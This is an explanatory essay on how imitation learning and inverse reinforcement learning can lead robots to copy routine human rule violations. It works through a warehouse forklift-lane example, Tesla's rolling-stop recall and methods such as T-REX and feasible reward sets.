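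On a warehouse floor with a routine violation, both assumptions pick out the wrong trips. A filter given the 100 recorded trips and a guess that 80% are correct keeps all 80 crossings and discards the 20 trips on which the worker followed the rule. It does so because a policy that always predicts the lane fits the 80 crossings with zero error. If the filter kept 60 crossings and all 20 walkway trips instead, the best single prediction would be 0.75 and the squared errors would add up to 15. A robot that draws its actions at random from the recorded trips would cross on 80% of its trips without the filter and on all of them with it.

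The experiments show a hint of the same weakness. Across the five tasks, the filter let through 8 of 104 clumsy successes, 15 of 104 accidental failures and 27 of 104 deliberate failures. On the can task, it let through 13 of the 30 deliberate failures. Sojib and Begum attribute this to the expert handling the can efficiently while pursuing a different goal, which gave the recordings much in common with correct ones. The filter caught all 20 deliberate failures on the block task, so the pattern isn't uniform. Still, a practised worker who takes a forbidden route is more like the expert handling the can than like a beginner using a phone.

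An older method by Sasaki and Yamashina relies on a similar assumption within each state. It retrains the policy several times, using each policy to set the weights for the next, and converges on the most common action, which at the packing table is the lane.

### Weighting by skill or by results

Another approach takes into account who made each recording. ILEED, a method published by Beliaev, Shih and colleagues in 2022, estimates each demonstrator's expertise along with the policy. In simplified form, it treats each person's behaviour as a mix of one shared expert policy and random choice, with a larger random share for less skilled people. The expertise estimate can vary by situation, so the method can rate someone as good at lifting boxes but bad at stacking them. Sojib and Begum object that ILEED does not allow for people improving with practice.

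A more serious problem for the warehouse is that the method can rate workers who follow the safety rule as random. Suppose that the 100 trips came from ten workers with ten trips each. Eight always cross the lane, and two always follow the rule and use the walkway. If the expert policy is to cross, the method can rate the eight as perfect and the two as random, so each of the 20 walkway trips had a probability of one half. If the expert policy is to use the walkway, each of the 80 crossings had a probability of one half instead. The first explanation makes the recordings 2⁶⁰ times as likely, roughly a billion billion, so the method would select it with great confidence.

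More recently, robot companies have begun to weight or label training data by results. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, a model that learns from demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts. A separate network estimates at each moment how many more steps the task will take, with a penalty for failure. An action's *advantage* is how much better or worse it turns out than the network predicted. The policy trains on all the actions, each labeled as high or low advantage, and the deployed robot is instructed to act like the high-advantage examples. Unlike discarding poor attempts, this lets the robot learn from them without imitating them.

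In the warehouse, a network trained to predict the remaining time will predict about 13.6 seconds at the packing table, which is the average trip time. Crossing the lane takes 1.6 seconds less than that, and using the walkway takes 6.4 seconds more. The crossings therefore get the good label, and a robot told to do well crosses the lane every time.

A large enough penalty for collisions would change this. The average penalty per crossing would have to exceed eight seconds, so if one crossing in 10,000 ended in a collision, the penalty for that collision would have to exceed 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours of work. A developer could easily choose such a number. But the 80 recorded crossings probably include no collision for the network to learn from, so somebody would have to add the information that the lane is dangerous.

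Human labels avoid these problems if the reviewers know the rule and apply it. A reviewer who marks every crossing as bad gives the robot the information that agreement, skill and speed leave out. The labels then depend on what the company asks its reviewers to look for. The most detailed public example comes from cars.

### Tesla and the stop sign

Drivers treat stop signs much as the box carrier treats the lane. The law requires a full stop, but many people slow down and roll through, and usually nothing happens. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has also rolled through stop signs, though in the best-known episode it had not picked up the habit from human drivers.

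In late 2020, Tesla's engineers added a feature that let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, the company specified seven conditions that all had to be met before a car could do this. These included that the driver had enabled the feature, that every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and that the car had detected no relevant pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars nearby.

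The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, disagreed with that answer, and Tesla recalled the software in early 2022. Basenor's *FSD vs. Rolling Stops*, a post on a vendor's blog, gives the number of cars as 53,822. Tesla removed the feature with an over-the-air update and said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. The company could find the violation and switch it off because it was explicit.

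The blogger Philip Greenspun quotes a passage from the biography *Elon Musk* about Tesla's new planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path. The planner learned from what human drivers had done in similar situations, and by early 2023 it had processed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. A Tesla engineer named Shroff said the company used only examples in which people had handled a situation well. Reviewers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

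Musk's five-star standard is sensible for comfort and courtesy, but its implications are less clear at an empty junction. A passenger might well give five stars to a driver who rolls gently past the stop sign, so a reviewer who followed Musk's instruction carefully could still approve an illegal rolling stop.

Musk demonstrated the learned system, version 12, in a livestream in August 2023. Kothari (2023) reports in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* that Musk said the system had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people in Tesla's data stopped. The percentage must depend heavily on what Tesla counts as a stop, but if it is roughly right, a faithful copy of the average driver would stop at about one stop sign in 200, and a policy that takes the most likely action would never stop.

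Tesla therefore trained the system separately to obey the sign, which Musk said it did because regulators insisted. Kothari doesn't describe the method. Within behaviour cloning, one way would be to give full stops a larger weight. With one full stop for every 199 rolling ones, a weight of 199 would bring the policy only to an even chance of stopping, and reaching 99% would take a weight of 19,701. At that point the developer has more or less given up on copying drivers and is teaching the rule, with the few drivers who follow it as illustrations. (For the forklift lane, where compliance is less rare, a weight of 396 would do.)

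During the livestream, the car slowed at one stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping completely. It seems to have kept the drivers' habit despite the extra training, although a single incident could have other causes, such as the car misjudging where the line was. Basenor says on its blog that FSD now makes full stops and sometimes stops twice. That would suggest the correction eventually worked, but a seller's blog is weak evidence.

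A later version of Tesla's driving software, FSD V15, reached early-access users in November 2026. According to Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, it learns from the routes that other Tesla drivers take at the start and end of their trips. If local drivers habitually cut through a private car park, the car could also learn that habit from their routes, depending on what Tesla filters out.

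In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into a broader set of violations, covering about 2.88 million cars (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). It listed 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Most involved cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) cited 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, and asked Tesla to explain the causes.

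In January, Tesla told NHTSA (2026) that 8,313 records still needed to be checked by hand. It was then given until February 23, 2026 to submit part of its answer. Electrek reported that the inquiry was still open in March.

A separate NHTSA file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), records a petition, received in September 2026, to investigate whether about 1,000 of Tesla's driverless taxis speed past schools. The evidence so far is four incidents without a crash, three of them from social media videos. The regulator has not decided whether to investigate, and Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, puts the deadline at around January 21, 2027.

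This evidence doesn't show that the cars learned to break the law from human drivers. NHTSA's documents do not mention imitation or training data, and they point to other possible causes. Some owners complained that the car failed to detect or display the correct state of a traffic light. Several red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, possibly because the system had trouble with something about that junction. Tesla has since taken action there. NHTSA also asked how the software handles conflicts between its map and its camera data.

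Imitation more plausibly explains some of the violations than others. Many people speed near schools, but very few deliberately turn into oncoming traffic, so a policy would have had few such turns to copy. Even the speeding may have another cause, since a car that misreads the sign or the time of day would look the same to an observer as one that learned to speed from human drivers. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need to know whether the car recognised the school zone and how fast the drivers in its training clips drove through such zones.

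## Inferring goals from workers who do not act optimally

Behaviour cloning trains the warehouse robot to cross the forklift lane without inferring why the worker crosses it. Engineers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to look for a reason in the recorded trips. Standard IRL assumes that people often do what benefits them. Each crossing saves the worker eight seconds, so IRL can easily produce a reward function that rewards the shortcut.

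### If the worker never errs

Kalman posed a version of the IRL problem for control engineering in 1964, according to *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave IRL its modern form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Under this assumption, a reward function explains the behaviour if, in every state, the demonstrator's action leads to at least as much expected future reward as any other action.

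For the packing table, suppose that the worker's score for a trip, or utility, is

U = −w × (seconds taken) − k × (1 for crossing the lane, 0 for using the walkway)

where w is the cost of a second and k is the cost of crossing. The walkway scores −20w and the lane −12w − k, so crossing is at least as good whenever k is no more than 8w. Setting w to 1 measures k in seconds. If the worker always crossed, every k up to 8 would fit. The worker might hate the lane but hate the longer walk slightly more (k = 7), not care about it (k = 0), or enjoy dodging forklifts (k = −5). Setting both w and k to zero also works, because someone who cares about nothing has no reason to avoid any route.

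Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. More footage from the same warehouse would not solve it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can rule out a reward that is the same everywhere. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. For a worker who always crosses, that reward function has the lowest k the engineers allow, so this rule favours the explanation in which the lane bothers the worker least.

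The recorded worker crosses on only 80% of trips. An optimal agent mixes two routes only if they are equally good, so if we assume the worker is optimal, k must be exactly 8. Even one walkway trip in 1,000 would give the same value. With k at 8, the robot has no reason to prefer either route, and its choice would depend on an arbitrary detail of the software.

### If the worker errs at random

Most IRL methods therefore assume that people sometimes choose the worse option. In the usual version, *Boltzmann rationality*, the probability of an option grows exponentially with its utility:

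P(lane) = exp(β U_lane) / [exp(β U_lane) + exp(β U_walkway)]

The number β (beta) sets how reliably the worker picks the better route. The worker is equally likely to pick either route when β is zero, and almost never errs when β is very high. The natural logarithm of P(lane)/P(walkway) is β(8 − k), which must equal ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If β is 0.5, then 0.5(8 − k) ≈ 1.39, so k is about 5.2.

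On this estimate, the worker dislikes a crossing about as much as 5.2 extra seconds of walking. Taking the lane is therefore equivalent to 12 + 5.2 = 17.2 seconds of walking, compared with 20 for the walkway. A robot that maximises this reward takes the lane on every trip. Because the inference treats the worker's 20 walkway trips as mistakes, the robot commits the violation more often than the worker did. The robot could instead choose at random with the Boltzmann probabilities, but then it would cross 80% of the time, as a behaviour clone would.

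The same procedure works well for slips. If the worker drifted into the lane on only 5% of trips, k would be about 13.9 and the robot would never cross. For any positive β, the robot does what the worker did on most trips, so it drops occasional errors but adopts those the worker made more than half the time.

The robot also applies the 5.2 seconds in other buildings. It uses the walkway where the lane saves four seconds and crosses where the lane saves 30. The number of forklifts doesn't affect its choice unless the engineers let k vary with traffic and the footage shows the worker reacting to traffic.

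In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) reached the exponential formula from a different starting point. They describe each route by features such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and look for probabilities over routes that reproduce the demonstrators' average features. Many sets of probabilities do this, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond those averages. For the box carrier, the averages are 13.6 seconds and 0.8 lane crossings per trip, so the model has to reproduce the rule-breaking too.

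Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On trips held back from training, the predicted routes overlapped with the drivers' actual routes for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route. The researchers could also express the learned penalties for turns and road types in seconds, much like k here. None of the 22 features recorded whether a turn was legal, so if drivers often made illegal left turns to save time, the model would just have learned a smaller penalty for left turns.

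The method is also sensitive to how engineers count routes, because it gives equally good routes equal probabilities. Suppose the walkway splits around a rack, creating two equally long routes that follow the rule, and the worker takes each on 10% of trips. The equation then becomes 0.5(8 − k) = ln(0.8/0.1), and k falls to about 3.8. The worker doesn't like the lane any more than before, but k falls because the model now counts two alternatives to the lane instead of one.

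*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) estimates the probability of each possible reward function rather than choosing one. The method starts from a *prior*, the probability it gives each reward function before it uses any footage, and updates it using a Boltzmann model of the expert's actions. With β still at 0.5 and a flat prior on k, the 100 trips give an estimate of 5.2 seconds for k, with a standard deviation of about half a second.

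This uncertainty does not make the robot cautious. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy under it is the optimal policy for the average reward function, and with k averaging 5.2, that policy still uses the lane. A different prior could change this. Suppose the site's safety manager thinks a crossing is as bad as a minute's delay, and the engineers use a bell-shaped prior centred on 60 seconds. To outweigh the 100 trips, the prior would need a standard deviation below about 1.9 seconds, which would more or less amount to giving the robot the answer, and more footage would require an even narrower prior.

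Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the expert's policy does not change over time or depend on what happened earlier. A worker who starts each hour on the walkway and switches to the lane after falling behind the quota violates this assumption, unless the state includes the number of boxes delivered so far. The calculation takes β as given, though other pairs of β and k would explain the same 80%.

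### Learning from failures

A robot can learn more from demonstrations if someone tells it which ones were bad. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that Shiarlis and colleagues published in 2016. The method takes a list of features and demonstrations that a person has labelled as successes or failures. It adapts maximum-entropy IRL to find a policy that matches the average features of the successes and avoids matching those of the failures.

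If success means getting the box to the dock, all 100 of the box carrier's trips succeed, so there are no failures to learn from. A reviewer could label the trips that cross the lane as failures, but the successes would then average 20 seconds with no crossings, and the failures 12 seconds with one. These labels would fit equally well whether the lane is bad or speed is bad, so a robot trained on them might stay out of the lane but also move slowly. To separate the two explanations, the reviewer would need some fast walkway trips and some slow crossings.

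### Learning from rankings

The method that Brown and colleagues introduced, called T-REX, uses rankings instead. Its input is a set of demonstrations ordered from worst to best, which can all be poor. A neural network assigns a reward to each moment, and the rewards add up to a total R for each demonstration. Training adjusts the network so that the better of two demonstrations usually gets the higher total, using the formula

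P(B is better than A) = exp(R_B) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

The robot then practises by reinforcement learning with the network as its scorekeeper.

An ordinary IRL method looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, which ties the robot to the demonstrator's level. T-REX only looks for a reward that ranks the better demonstrations above the worse ones, and the robot can use that reward to outperform the best one. On simulated robots and Atari games, T-REX often more than doubled the performance of the best demonstration. A ranking also eliminates the all-zero reward, which would make every demonstration equally good. In the follow-up paper *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) show that each randomly chosen comparison halves the remaining ambiguity on average, so about seven would remove 99% of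 it. They add that nobody can sample comparisons that way in practice.

The simulated robots had to move forward as fast as possible without falling over, and the rankings came from the true score for that task. Brown and colleagues also gave each robot a fixed penalty for straining its joints, which they describe as a standard "safety prior". So even in this simple task, one safeguard came from the engineers rather than the ranked demonstrations.

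In the warehouse, what the robot learns depends on what the person ranking the trips cares about. If a shift manager ranks them by speed, crossings rank highest and the robot learns to cross. Suppose a safety manager instead ranks a 20-second walkway trip first, a 25-second walkway trip second and a 12-second crossing last. The first comparison shows that the manager prefers less time on the walkway. The second shows that 25 seconds on the walkway is better than 12 seconds plus a crossing, so k must be more than 13. The robot will then stay out of this lane, but it might still enter one where crossing saves 30 seconds.

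Ranking attempts by time can mislead a robot when workers pick up shortcuts as they gain experience. Brown and colleagues found that T-REX could learn good policies by watching a beginner improve, with later attempts ranked as better. But on a shift where most people cut across the lane, a newcomer might use the walkway in the first week and the lane by the fourth. The newcomer would be getting faster, but T-REX would also learn that crossing the lane is part of getting better at the job.

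The follow-up paper's method, D-REX, needs no human rankings. It trains a behaviour clone on the demonstrations, then runs the clone with increasing random noise in its actions and ranks the noisier runs lower. T-REX learns a reward function from that ranking. The method relies on the demonstrations being better than random behaviour and on noise making the clone perform worse. In tests on simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX could significantly outperform the demonstrator. According to *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), however, performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex settings.

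Adding noise can make a routine violation less common, which is a problem for D-REX. Brown and colleagues explain that features more common in the noise-free runs are likely to be good ones. Without noise, the box carrier's clone crosses the lane on 80% of trips. If noise makes it choose its route by coin toss half the time, it crosses on 65% of trips, and if it always chooses by coin toss, it crosses on 50%. Lane crossings are therefore most common in the top-ranked runs, and D-REX would count them as a sign of skill. Noise in individual steps could have a different effect. For example, a stumbling robot might spend longer in the lane, which would make time spent there look bad.

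Both papers assume that the demonstrator is trying, perhaps unsuccessfully, to optimise the true reward. That assumption fits a beginner fumbling with a controller, but the box carrier is probably trying to make the quota and succeeding.

### Declaring how imperfect each worker is

As Osa and colleagues noted, many imitation methods implicitly assume a single expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) showed that recordings of less skilled people can narrow down the possible reward functions, but its method still relied on one optimal demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Their method instead requires a declared numerical upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour.

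The method has three steps:

1. Measure how often each demonstrator takes each action in each state, counting later moments for less.
2. For each demonstrator, find every reward function under which that person's shortfall is within the declared bound.
3. Keep only the reward functions that pass for all the demonstrators.

The remaining reward functions form the *feasible reward set*. Each bound is a set of linear inequalities, so standard software can handle small problems. These steps don't require a model of how people make errors, so there is no β to guess.

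Take again the ten workers of whom eight always cross the lane and two always use the walkway. If k is above 8, each crosser loses k − 8 seconds a trip compared with the best route. If k is below 8, each walkway user loses 8 − k. On the safety manager's view that a crossing costs 60 seconds, the crossers fall short by 52 seconds and the walkway users by nothing. The table shows how the bounds affect the result. (Kim and colleagues scale rewards to add up to one, but the bounds can be converted to seconds.)

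| Who sets the bounds | Bound for each crosser | Bound for each walkway user | Values of k that remain | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shift manager who cares only about speed | 0 seconds | 8 seconds | 0 to 8 | Lane |
| Someone who thinks all ten are nearly perfect | 1 second | 1 second | 7 to 9 | Could be either |
| The safety manager | 52 seconds | 0 seconds | 8 to 60 | Walkway |

(At exactly 8, the routes tie.) The footage is identical in all three rows. In the last row, two careful workers outweigh eight who cross. None of the methods based on agreement or frequency would produce this result.

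### What the bounds can guarantee

Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set. A new demonstrator is most useful if they have a tight bound and do things that nobody in the data has done. Another thousand trips by people who always cross would add nothing.

They also give two guarantees that the method comes close to the right set of reward functions, meaning those under which the ideal behaviour is optimal. Both guarantees require the bounds to be true under the intended reward. The error is how far the ideal behaviour falls short of optimal under the worst reward function left in the feasible set.

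The first guarantee applies if some demonstrator, or some weighted average of demonstrators, behaves almost ideally and has a small bound. The error is then at most its distance from ideal behaviour plus its bound. In the safety manager's row, the two walkway users behave ideally and have a bound of zero, so the error is zero.

The second guarantee holds with a finite number of workers whose different failings expose different wrong reward functions, even if none of them is close to ideal. For example, one worker might keep out of the lane but drop boxes, while another crosses it but stacks them perfectly. If the bound on the second worker's shortfall has almost no slack, a reward function that undervalues careful stacking pushes the shortfall over the limit, and the method discards that function.

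This guarantee fails if everyone always crosses. Under a reward function that favours the lane, people who always cross act optimally, so they satisfy any declared bound. The right answer then has to come from outside the footage or from at least one person who sometimes takes the walkway.

### Two counterexamples

Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which older methods go badly wrong even though the error bound for their own method is arbitrarily small. Their example for maximum-entropy IRL has two actions, which could be taking the walkway and crossing the lane. One good worker nearly always takes the walkway, and many bad workers always cross the lane. The maximum-entropy method gives each worker a β based on their declared bound, but fits one reward function to everyone's trips at once. With enough bad workers, the fitted reward function favors crossing the lane.

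This can take many bad workers. If the good worker's β is 5 and each bad worker's is 0.1, the formula in the proof shows that 95 bad workers are enough to put the lane's reward at least 0.5 above the walkway's, on a scale where the two add up to one. So weighting the careful worker 50 times as heavily raises the number of bad workers needed to cause the problem but doesn't solve it. A hundred workers sharing a habit is not unusual in a large warehouse.

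The example used against rankings has three actions. In a warehouse version, one worker takes the walkway, two almost always cross the lane, and a fourth leaves the box behind. The ranking method is given only three comparisons, which correctly rank each of the first three workers above the fourth. Two of these comparisons favor crossing, and the method assigns all the reward to the lane and none to the walkway.

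This counterexample works only if the method has to divide a fixed total of reward among the actions. The T-REX formula sets no such total, and without one these comparisons don't determine which of the two routes is better. Even with a fixed total, one direct comparison that ranks the walkway above the lane would reverse the result. Reviewers should therefore compare safe and unsafe ways of doing the same job, not just finished jobs with unfinished ones.

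### The experiments

In their first experiment, Kim and colleagues simulate a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move a traveller to another square. The ideal policy takes the right action at every portal, while each demonstrator knows only some of the portals and ignores the rest. The second experiment trains a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of the five demonstrators can use only one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the others. The score is how often the trained model prefers a correct solution to one with a single wrong tool, so random guessing would score 0.5.

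| Test | Measure | Feasible reward set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last (1 to 20 people) | Error, lower is better | 0.428 to 0.002 | 0.594 to 0.330 |
| Grid, each demonstrator knows one different portal (1 to 20 people) | Error, lower is better | 0.389 to 0.043 | 0.564 to 0.550 |
| Arithmetic, each demonstrator knows one different tool (1 to 5 people) | Share of correct preferences, higher is better | 0.637 to 0.752 | 0.323 on average |

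The second row is the most impressive. Data from twenty people, each ignorant about 19 portals, together contains almost everything needed to recover the right reward. The maximum-entropy method does worse than a coin toss on the arithmetic task. On the portal task, it barely improves as more people join, because most of the data at any portal comes from people who ignore it.

Each demonstrator in these experiments is ignorant in different places, though, so the correct action at every portal appears somewhere in the data. Workers on a shift where a violation is routine are more likely to share the same fault. The demonstrators are computer programs, and the experiments involve no robots. The maximum-entropy method used the same β for every demonstrator, so the results don't show how well it would perform with a better estimate of each one's skill.

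### Choosing a reward from the set

A robot needs one reward function, but a feasible set usually contains many. Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the demonstrators' average performance most exceeds that of a *baseline*, a policy that should be much worse than the demonstrators'. If engineers have no obvious baseline, they can use a policy that acts at random.

That default backfires for the ten workers. A random robot is a bad baseline because, by the safety manager's standards, it behaves better than they do. It crosses on 50% of trips, whereas they cross on 80% on average. The gap between them is 0.3(8 − k) seconds, which is largest at the smallest k the bounds allow. Even with the safety manager's bounds, the method picks k = 8, where the routes tie. If the manager had allowed the walkway users one second of imperfection, the method would pick 7 and the robot would always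 cross.

A baseline that always crosses the lane fixes this. The gap becomes 0.2(k − 8), and the method picks 60. Kim and colleagues used a baseline of this kind in the arithmetic experiment. It wrote "unknown" for every tool, the same mistake the demonstrators made. They also allow direct statements about how much better one demonstrator is than another. If the safety manager says that the walkway users do better than the crossers by at least ten seconds a trip, k must be at least 18, and the robot uses the walkway whatever the baseline.

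In each case, the robot stays out of the lane because someone has said that crossing it is bad. That person does not have to write a complete reward function, and may find it easier to bound how far each worker falls short than to set an exact penalty for a crossing. But they must first decide what counts as falling short. A bound of zero for the workers who cross is correct if the purpose is speed but wrong if it includes safety, and the footage does not help in choosing between those purposes.

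Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose bounds and gradually tightening them while checking the system's performance on data held back from training. If the company measures performance in boxes per hour, this procedure would tend to tighten the bound on the crossers. If the company also counts near misses with forklifts, the procedure might tighten the bound on the walkway users instead.

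## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preference, pressure and mistake

The estimate that a lane crossing bothers the worker as much as 5.2 extra seconds of walking assumes that w, the weight the worker gives to each second, is 1 with or without a quota to meet. Suppose the quota doubles this weight, so that w was 2 while the camera was running. The eight seconds that a crossing saves then count as 16, the equation becomes 0.5(16 − k) = ln 4, and k is about 13.2.

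Both values of k fit the 80% exactly, but they lead a robot to take different routes. If the robot works under no quota, its engineers set w back to 1. With k at 5.2, it always crosses, as before. With k at 13.2, the lane totals 12 + 13.2 = 25.2, compared with 20 for the walkway, so it keeps to the walkway. The robot's route depends on how much the quota raised the weight the worker gave each second, and any increase above about 35% switches it to the walkway.

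### Other explanations of the same trips

Footage from other buildings can settle this only if the worker's reliability, β, really is 0.5. In that case, where the lane saves only four seconds, a worker with w = 1 and k = 5.2 crosses on 35% of trips, and one with w = 2 and k = 13.2 crosses on 7%. But someone who feels no pressure (w = 1), chooses more reliably (β = 1) and has a k of 6.6 would also cross on 80% of trips in this building and 7% in the other. Only the products βw and βk affect the probabilities, so doubling w and k while halving β leaves them unchanged in any building with the same quota. With k at 6.6, the robot would again use the lane.

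The worker may also be wrong about the lane. Suppose they think crossing in front of a moving forklift is as bad as a minute's delay, and crossing an empty lane has no downside. If they believe forklifts use the lane on only 8.7% of trips, crossing seems as bad, on average, as a delay of 5.2 seconds, the same figure as before. If forklifts are really there half the time, crossing is as bad as a 30-second delay, and by their own standards they should be on the walkway.

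On most trips the worker may not be choosing. If they drift into the lane out of habit on 75 trips and think about the route on the other 25, they need to cross on only five of those 25 to reach 80 crossings. Crossing on a fifth of the trips they think about gives a k of about 10.8, and a robot with that k would stay on the walkway. The numbers would be the same if pallets had blocked the walkway on those 75 trips, out of the camera's view.

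Economists who infer preferences from choices explain the apparent randomness by assuming that people choose the best option every time, using information that the observer lacks (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Under that assumption, the 20 walkway trips would not be errors. Perhaps the worker knew that a careless driver was on shift.

A good statistical fit does not help us choose between these accounts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a maximum-entropy model can fit any policy that gives every action some chance, and that the reward function it yields need not be the person's own.

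### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how general the problem is. They treat a policy π as the result of applying a *planner* p to a reward function R, so that p(R) = π. The planner stands for everything that turns a person's goals into actions, including skill, bias and error. The Boltzmann formula is one possible planner. The observer must infer both p and R from π alone. They assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so their argument does not depend on a shortage of footage.

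Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always outputs the observed policy. So the box carrier could want speed, exercise or a collision, and some planner would still produce the same 100 trips. This makes it risky for the robot to act on a guess. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the footage gives it at least half the largest possible loss.

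Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would work here. They measured the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Three absurd pairs turn out to be about as simple as any pair can be:

| Planner | Reward function | What a robot with this reward function does |
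|---|---|---|
| Does the same thing whatever the goal | Zero for everything | Anything, since every action scores the same |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | One point for doing what the worker did, zero otherwise | Copies the worker |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Minus one point for doing what the worker did, zero otherwise | Anything except what the worker did |

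These three pairs are simple because each consists of a program for the worker's policy and a few extra lines. No pair that fits can be much shorter than that program, because every such pair must contain enough information to reproduce the policy.

Another troublesome account reverses both the goals and the competence in a sensible one. In the sensible account, the worker wants to deliver boxes quickly and stay unhurt, and is fairly good at both. In the reversed account, the worker wants to be slow and to be run over, but chooses badly at every step. Both accounts predict the same trips, and the reversal adds only a couple of minus signs to the program. A robot that pursued the reversed goals competently would work slowly and put itself in the path of forklifts.

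The remaining step is to show that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but call it a conjecture. The sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, and people disagree about both. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Someone in a California office may therefore misinterpret footage from Karur.

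This result shows that behaviour and simplicity are not enough to rank the possible explanations of what a worker does, not that all of them are equally plausible. One modest extra assumption, such as that workers don't want forklifts to hit them, rules out the reversed account. The result also doesn't stop a robot from predicting what the worker will do, since the observer in the argument can already do that perfectly. The simplicity argument depends on the programming language. Somebody could design one in which the sensible account has the shortest program, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language would be like that.

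Inverse reinforcement learning can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Most of those travellers were presumably free to take the route they liked, so it did little harm to assume they were roughly rational. It is harder to infer what a worker prefers when a quota limits their choices.

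### When the rationality model is slightly wrong

Engineers have to assume some planner, and it will never be exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how much error the usual assumptions can tolerate. Assuming that people are optimal leaves no room for error. Assuming Boltzmann rationality leaves much more, because the inferred reward function still has the right best policy as long as the real person takes the best action more often than any other in every state, whatever they do the rest of the time.

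A wrong β does even less harm, because it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. Any β from 0.1 to 5 gives the box carrier a k between −5.9 and 7.7, and the lane ranks first every time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses experts who are somewhat more or less random than the learner assumes and bounds the resulting loss by the square of the mismatch, so small errors cause very little loss.

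Pressure is a different sort of error. If the intended reward function has no quota and k is 13.2, the walkway is the best route, but the worker takes the lane four times as often. This breaks the condition the Boltzmann guarantee depends on.

In a later paper, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached gloomier conclusions. A small change in the observed policy can go with a very different reward function. In the warehouse, a worker with k = 7.9 crosses on 51% of trips and one with k = 8.1 on 49%, but robots trained on the two would take opposite routes. (This error is mostly harmless, since the wrong route costs only a tenth of a second by the worker's own reckoning.)

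They also prove that the standard methods can go badly wrong if the engineers are even slightly mistaken about how the world responds to actions or about the *discount rate*, which is how much a reward one step away is worth to a person relative to the same reward now. For example, a reward function might give 990 points for stepping into the middle of the forklift lane and deduct 1,000 points for leaving it one step later. At a discount rate of 0.99, the deduction is worth 990 points now, so the two amounts cancel, have no effect on behaviour, and can't be detected from footage. At 0.98, the deduction is worth only 980, so standing in the lane gains 10 points. If both amounts were a million times larger, the error would be too.

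Such a reward function is bizarre, and engineers who allow only a penalty per second and a penalty per crossing have already excluded it. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward function satisfies them. They also mention *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, which found that wrong assumptions about which options a person has can be catastrophic. The blocked walkway case involves this kind of error, and restricting the reward function to two penalties does not fix it.

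Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct a tiny bias that ruins the inference, but it has to distort exactly the actions that appear in the data. Under a smoothness condition, they prove that the expected error in the inferred reward function is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the assumed model came closer to how these people played, the estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved.

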